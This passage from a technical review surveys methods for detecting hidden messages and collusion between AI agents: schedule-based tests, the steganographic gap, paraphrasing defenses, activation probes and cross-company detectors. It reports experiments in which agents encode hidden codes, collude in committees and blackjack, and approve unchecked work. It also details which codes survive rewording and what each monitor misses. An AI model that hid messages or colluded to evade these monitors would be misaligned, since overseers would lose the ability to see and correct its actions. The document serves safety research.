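At least two of the three types, say A and B, must lead to the same message. The second agent then can't tell an order for A from an order for B, so it is wrong for one of them when the delivered connector is of type A, and again when it is of type B. Every protocol therefore fails on at least two of the nine combinations, and choosing between protocols at random doesn't help. If all combinations are equally common, the team is right at most 7/9 (about 78%) of the time. A team that reliably does better has used a third message value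 or another route.

The limit of 78% is an inequality, and no linear equality between answer probabilities would reveal the problem. This is because perfect matching can be written as a combination of four protocols that each need at most two message values. In the first, the agent with the order reports only whether the type is A, and the other agent says "match" only if both types are A. The second and third do the same for B and C, and the fourth never says "match". Adding the probabilities of each answer under the first three protocols and subtracting twice the probabilities under the fourth gives perfect matching. The weights, 1 + 1 + 1 − 2, add up to one, so any linear equality that holds for all four protocols also holds for perfect matching.

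Any equality that holds for all four protocols also holds for this weighted sum, and therefore for perfect matching. An inequality need not hold for the sum, because subtracting a protocol reverses the direction of its inequality. The agents can't carry out the sum themselves, because they can't use a protocol minus two times. Akbar and colleagues prove that equalities carry over in this way for every schedule. Messages with two possible values already allow every dependence that an equality could rule out, so only an inequality can reveal that a message carried too much.

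They also analyse a small lookup task. Two agents hold one bit each, and a third has a bit that determines which of the two it must report. The first agent sends its bit to the second, which then sends one message to the third. All equalities hold however many values that last message can take, but the number of values limits how often the third agent can be right when all inputs are equally likely. The limit is 75% with two possible values, 87.5% with three and 100% with four.

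A monitor can find such limits in general by listing every deterministic protocol that fits the schedule and using a program to check whether some random mixture of them would produce the observed behaviour. For three agents with one bit each, where two of the agents broadcast a message, the list already contains 65,536 different behaviours. Agents that exchange paragraphs of text have far too many possible protocols to list.

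### How far real agents are from a fixed schedule

The theorem about equalities relies on several assumptions:

- The times and recipients of messages are fixed, whatever the agents have seen.
- No message depends on an output that an agent has already given.
- A message may be any function of what its sender knows, and it arrives unaltered.
- Whatever the agents share from the start is independent of their inputs.

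Fixed timing is the hardest to achieve. Language model agents usually choose when to write and to whom, and even silence can carry information, as in the recall task. Ordinary scheduling software can also violate this condition. If the software starts the price agent only after the delivery agent has finished, and incomplete deliveries take longer to check, the starting time reveals something about the delivery. The monitor would correctly detect that information had reached the price agent, even though no one had sent a hidden message. An operator could avoid this by delivering messages at fixed times and sending empty ones when there is nothing to report, but this would slow the team down.

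Shared knowledge can also cause false alarms. If both agents know that a supplier often delivers late, the price agent may reject that supplier's invoices more often, so its decisions will correlate with late deliveries even if the agents don't communicate. The operator can prevent this by assigning test inputs at random, provided that the agents behave the same way in tests as in ordinary work.

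### The steganographic gap

In most schedules some messages are allowed, and a monitor may want to know whether one of them has a hidden meaning. Anwar and colleagues test this by comparing how much the message helps its receiver and the sentinel, their trusted model of similar ability. Let U(Y|X) be the best average score that an agent can achieve on a question Y from the task description X alone, and U(Y|X,Z) the best it can achieve when it also has the message Z. The usable information in the message for that agent is

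I = U(Y|X,Z) − U(Y|X).

The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the sentinel's. The normalised gap is the steganographic gap divided by the receiver's usable information. If a message adds 40 points to the receiver's success rate and 10 to the sentinel's, the normalised gap is (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75, so three quarters of the help the receiver gets is unavailable to the sentinel.

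Usable information, unlike mutual information, depends on the reader's abilities. The data-processing inequality does not apply to it, so a clear summary can contain more usable information than the report it came from.

Current models are not very good at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues simulated hidden reasoning. They let Qwen2.5-14B read its own reasoning in plain text and gave the sentinel a version with some words in a simple cipher. When the sentinel was a copy of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them in cipher.

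In a second experiment, they trained small models to track coin flips using private codewords. The normalised gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that had none of the receiver's codewords, 0.29 for one that had half of them, and about zero for a copy of the receiver. The gap also fell when the sentinel had more time to reason, because it worked out some of the codewords.

A more capable sentinel is not always better. When the receiver was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to reason in a cipher, the gap was smaller with GPT-4.1 as the sentinel than with the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that related models may partly understand each other's codes.

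A message can be harmful even when the gap is zero. In another experiment, a model was trained to summarise loan applications on data in which the decision depended on the applicant's nationality. It learned to describe one group in a positive tone and the other in a negative one, without naming the nationality. An untrained copy could predict the decision from these summaries as well as the trained model could, with both right in 88% of cases. There was no positive gap, because nothing in the tone was hidden, but the summaries still passed on the discrimination.

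### What the gap can miss

The comparison works only if the sentinel can use ordinary content as well as the receiver can. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which a message is a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact. A receiver that interprets it properly is right 69% of the time, and a sentinel that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, so there is a gap of 19 points even though the message contains no hidden code. Trying several sentinels helps, because a gap that remains with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code.

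The auditor can also miss a hidden message by asking the wrong questions. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, some message has a gap of zero on all of them and a positive gap on another question. A second theorem shows that the gap can be zero in the test and positive in real use, because a message may help the receiver only in combination with a fact that the auditor left out of the test's background information.

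These theorems assume perfect encryption and an equally capable sentinel. Under the same assumptions, adding questions never weakens the audit, and a message that passes every question contains no hidden information that would help answer any of them. An auditor can therefore concentrate on the harms that matter most. For a team that handles patient records, for example, the questions could cover diagnoses and addresses instead of everything a message might contain.

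The method also works only if the auditor can replay the message, test the responses safely and see their effects during the test. It will underestimate the gap if the receiver deliberately performs badly or acts on the message only later.

### The limits of paraphrasing

Anwar and colleagues describe a more elaborate version of the rewording test, which Anthropic used on chains of thought when evaluating Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic collects reasoning that led to correct answers and has another model reword it. It then trains one copy of the original base model on the reasoning as written and another on the reworded version. If both copies do equally well, Anthropic concludes that the model did not need a hidden code.

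This conclusion holds only if the rewording removes any code and leaves the rest of the content intact. To test that, Anwar and colleagues planted six known codes in loan summaries, two each in the formatting, the wording and the content. A model trained on the code could predict every decision from the summaries, whereas the financial facts alone are enough to predict about 70% of them. They then reworded the summaries using a mild instruction and an aggressive one.

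| Location of the code | Accuracy after mild rewording | Accuracy after aggressive rewording | Steganographic gap before rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 96–100% | 61–74% | 34–52 points |
| Wording | 50–84% | 38–52% | 27–28 points |
| Content | 100% | 95–100% | 28–48 points |

The mild rewording fully removed only one of the six codes. The aggressive rewording disrupted all four codes hidden in formatting and wording but left those in the content almost untouched. This is hard to avoid, because a paraphrase that preserves the meaning also preserves any code carried by that meaning.

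The aggressive rewording also damaged the summaries. A language model that compared them with the originals flagged changes to relevant content in 16% of cases, compared with 3% for the mild rewording. In one case, annual expenses became monthly expenses. A model trained on reworded text may therefore do worse because the rewording removed facts, rather than because it removed a hidden code. The code may have survived if the model does equally well.

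The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, but its size was not always reliable. For one formatting code, the sentinel did badly partly because the summaries were in an unfamiliar style. When it first rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% and the gap fell from 52 to 35 points. The codes were also artificial, and Anwar and colleagues note that codes that arise during ordinary training may be easier to remove.

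### Reading the agents' activations

An operator that runs its own models can also monitor their activations, the numbers they compute internally while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers go with a certain behaviour. Earlier work used probes to detect deception by single models. Rose and colleagues extended this to collusion, where the monitor doesn't know which agents are involved.

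Their benchmark, NARCBench, starts with 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance. In each scenario, a committee of four agents discusses a choice between two options and votes. Rose and colleagues ran each scenario twice, once with honest agents and once with some agents instructed to push for a particular outcome and conceal their coordination. The colluding agents could first talk in a private channel.

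The probe scores each agent on how much its activations resemble those of colluding agents. One way to combine the scores is to take the highest. Another is to subtract the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest. For scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.1, the second method gives 1.9. Taking the highest score works well if collusion strongly affects one agent, while the second method suits pairs in which both agents change. Rose and colleagues know of no method that is best in every case, and none was best in all their tests.

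They tested four open-weight models. On committee scenarios from fields left out of the training data, every model reached an AUC of 1.00. The best method for each model also scored 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack game in which one player secretly signalled to another through ordinary table talk. Claude models that read only the transcripts could not recognise these games without examples of such signalling. With examples from the committee scenarios, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 games with collusion.

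The probes did less well on six new types of scenario, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news reports. AUC was still well above chance, but with Llama-3.1-70B and a false-alarm rate of 1%, even the best method caught only 38% of the runs with collusion. If one run in 1,000 involved collusion, 100,000 runs would produce about 38 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. On the blackjack game, the best method caught every game with collusion at the same false-alarm rate, but there were only 20 honest games. Even if none of them set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

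### Collusion that nobody instructed

In all these scenarios, the colluding agents had instructions to collude, so a probe might partly detect the instructions instead of the collusion. Rose and colleagues therefore also used an existing test in which two agents have to check each other's work. A fault in the test keeps their messages too short for a proper check, but they sometimes approve the work anyway.

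At least one agent did so in 229 of 480 rounds, and the agents' written explanations revealed coordination in only two of these. With probes trained on the committee scenarios, the five ways of combining activations or scores had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.73, and three did no better than chance. Rose and colleagues do not know how many of the 229 cases were deliberate and how many were poor judgement, so the low AUCs may partly reflect cases that were not collusion.

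Rose and colleagues suggest that a monitor could reduce false alarms by combining evidence from many interactions. The monitor would start with a total of one and, after each interaction, multiply it by a number that averages at most one when the agents are honest. If it raises an alarm when the total reaches 100, an honest team has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it, however long the monitor keeps watching. They have not yet tested this at scale.

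### Agents from different companies

A monitor cannot read activations if the agents belong to different companies, because no company gives its competitors access to its models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of suppliers whose agents bid for contracts on a shared platform. Some of them might agree on who wins each round, while each bid looks reasonable on its own. The platform can see the agents' messages, tool use and the timing of their actions, and sometimes only part of that.

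Ghanem proposes a detector that combines several signs of coordination in these records. For example, it measures whether an agent's messages are related to who wins across many auctions. It also randomly reassigns the agents' names in the records and checks whether the real pattern of winners differs noticeably from the shuffled ones. A supplier with lower costs would also produce an unusual pattern, so the platform would have to distinguish collusion from ordinary differences between companies.

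The detector sets its threshold using control runs without collusion. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would need about a thousand such runs, and they would have to resemble real auctions. Ghanem has not yet measured how well the detector works. According to the theory behind it, coordination that needs very little communication will be indistinguishable from chance.

### What each test needs

| Test | What the monitor needs | What it can miss |
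|---|---|---|
| Equalities from a schedule | inputs and outputs from many runs with fixed timing | too much information in a permitted message |
| Inequalities from a schedule | the same, plus a limit on the number of message values | information that fits within the limit |
| Steganographic gap | the message, the receiver, a matched sentinel and the right answers | facts that the auditor doesn't ask about |
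| Activation probes | access to the models and examples of collusion | collusion that differs from the examples |
| Records across companies | messages, tool use, timing and honest control runs | coordination that needs very little communication |

In the incident-routing task, one sender added a symbol that revealed a private bit, and the receiver used it to decide which cases got a second review. The schedule allows this message, so all the equalities hold. If the schedule permits all 32 combinations of route and symbol, the inequalities also hold. If it permits only 16 message values, the receiver can choose the correct route and match the review to the private bit for at most half of the 32 kinds of record. A higher rate would show that the receiver had more information than 16 values can carry.

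An auditor could also ask the receiver and a sentinel to guess the private bit. The receiver would always be right, while a sentinel that did not know the code would be right half the time, a gap of 50 percentage points. But the inequalities and the gap both require the private bit, so both methods depend on the trusted pairing that a monitor on the connection lacks.

An activation probe does not need the private bit for every case, but it must be trained on examples similar enough to this kind of leak. It also creates a privacy risk, because a model computes its activations from all of its input. A monitor with access to them might get as much information about the private record as it would from the record itself.

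How quickly the work grows with team size depends on the method. Reading activations takes one set of measurements per agent, so the work is roughly proportional to team size. Ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, but the monitor can rank the agents by their scores instead of checking every group. A complete test of a schedule must cover every combination of inputs, and with one bit per agent, each additional agent doubles the number of combinations. The work of measuring the steganographic gap depends on how many messages the auditor checks and how many questions it asks about each one.
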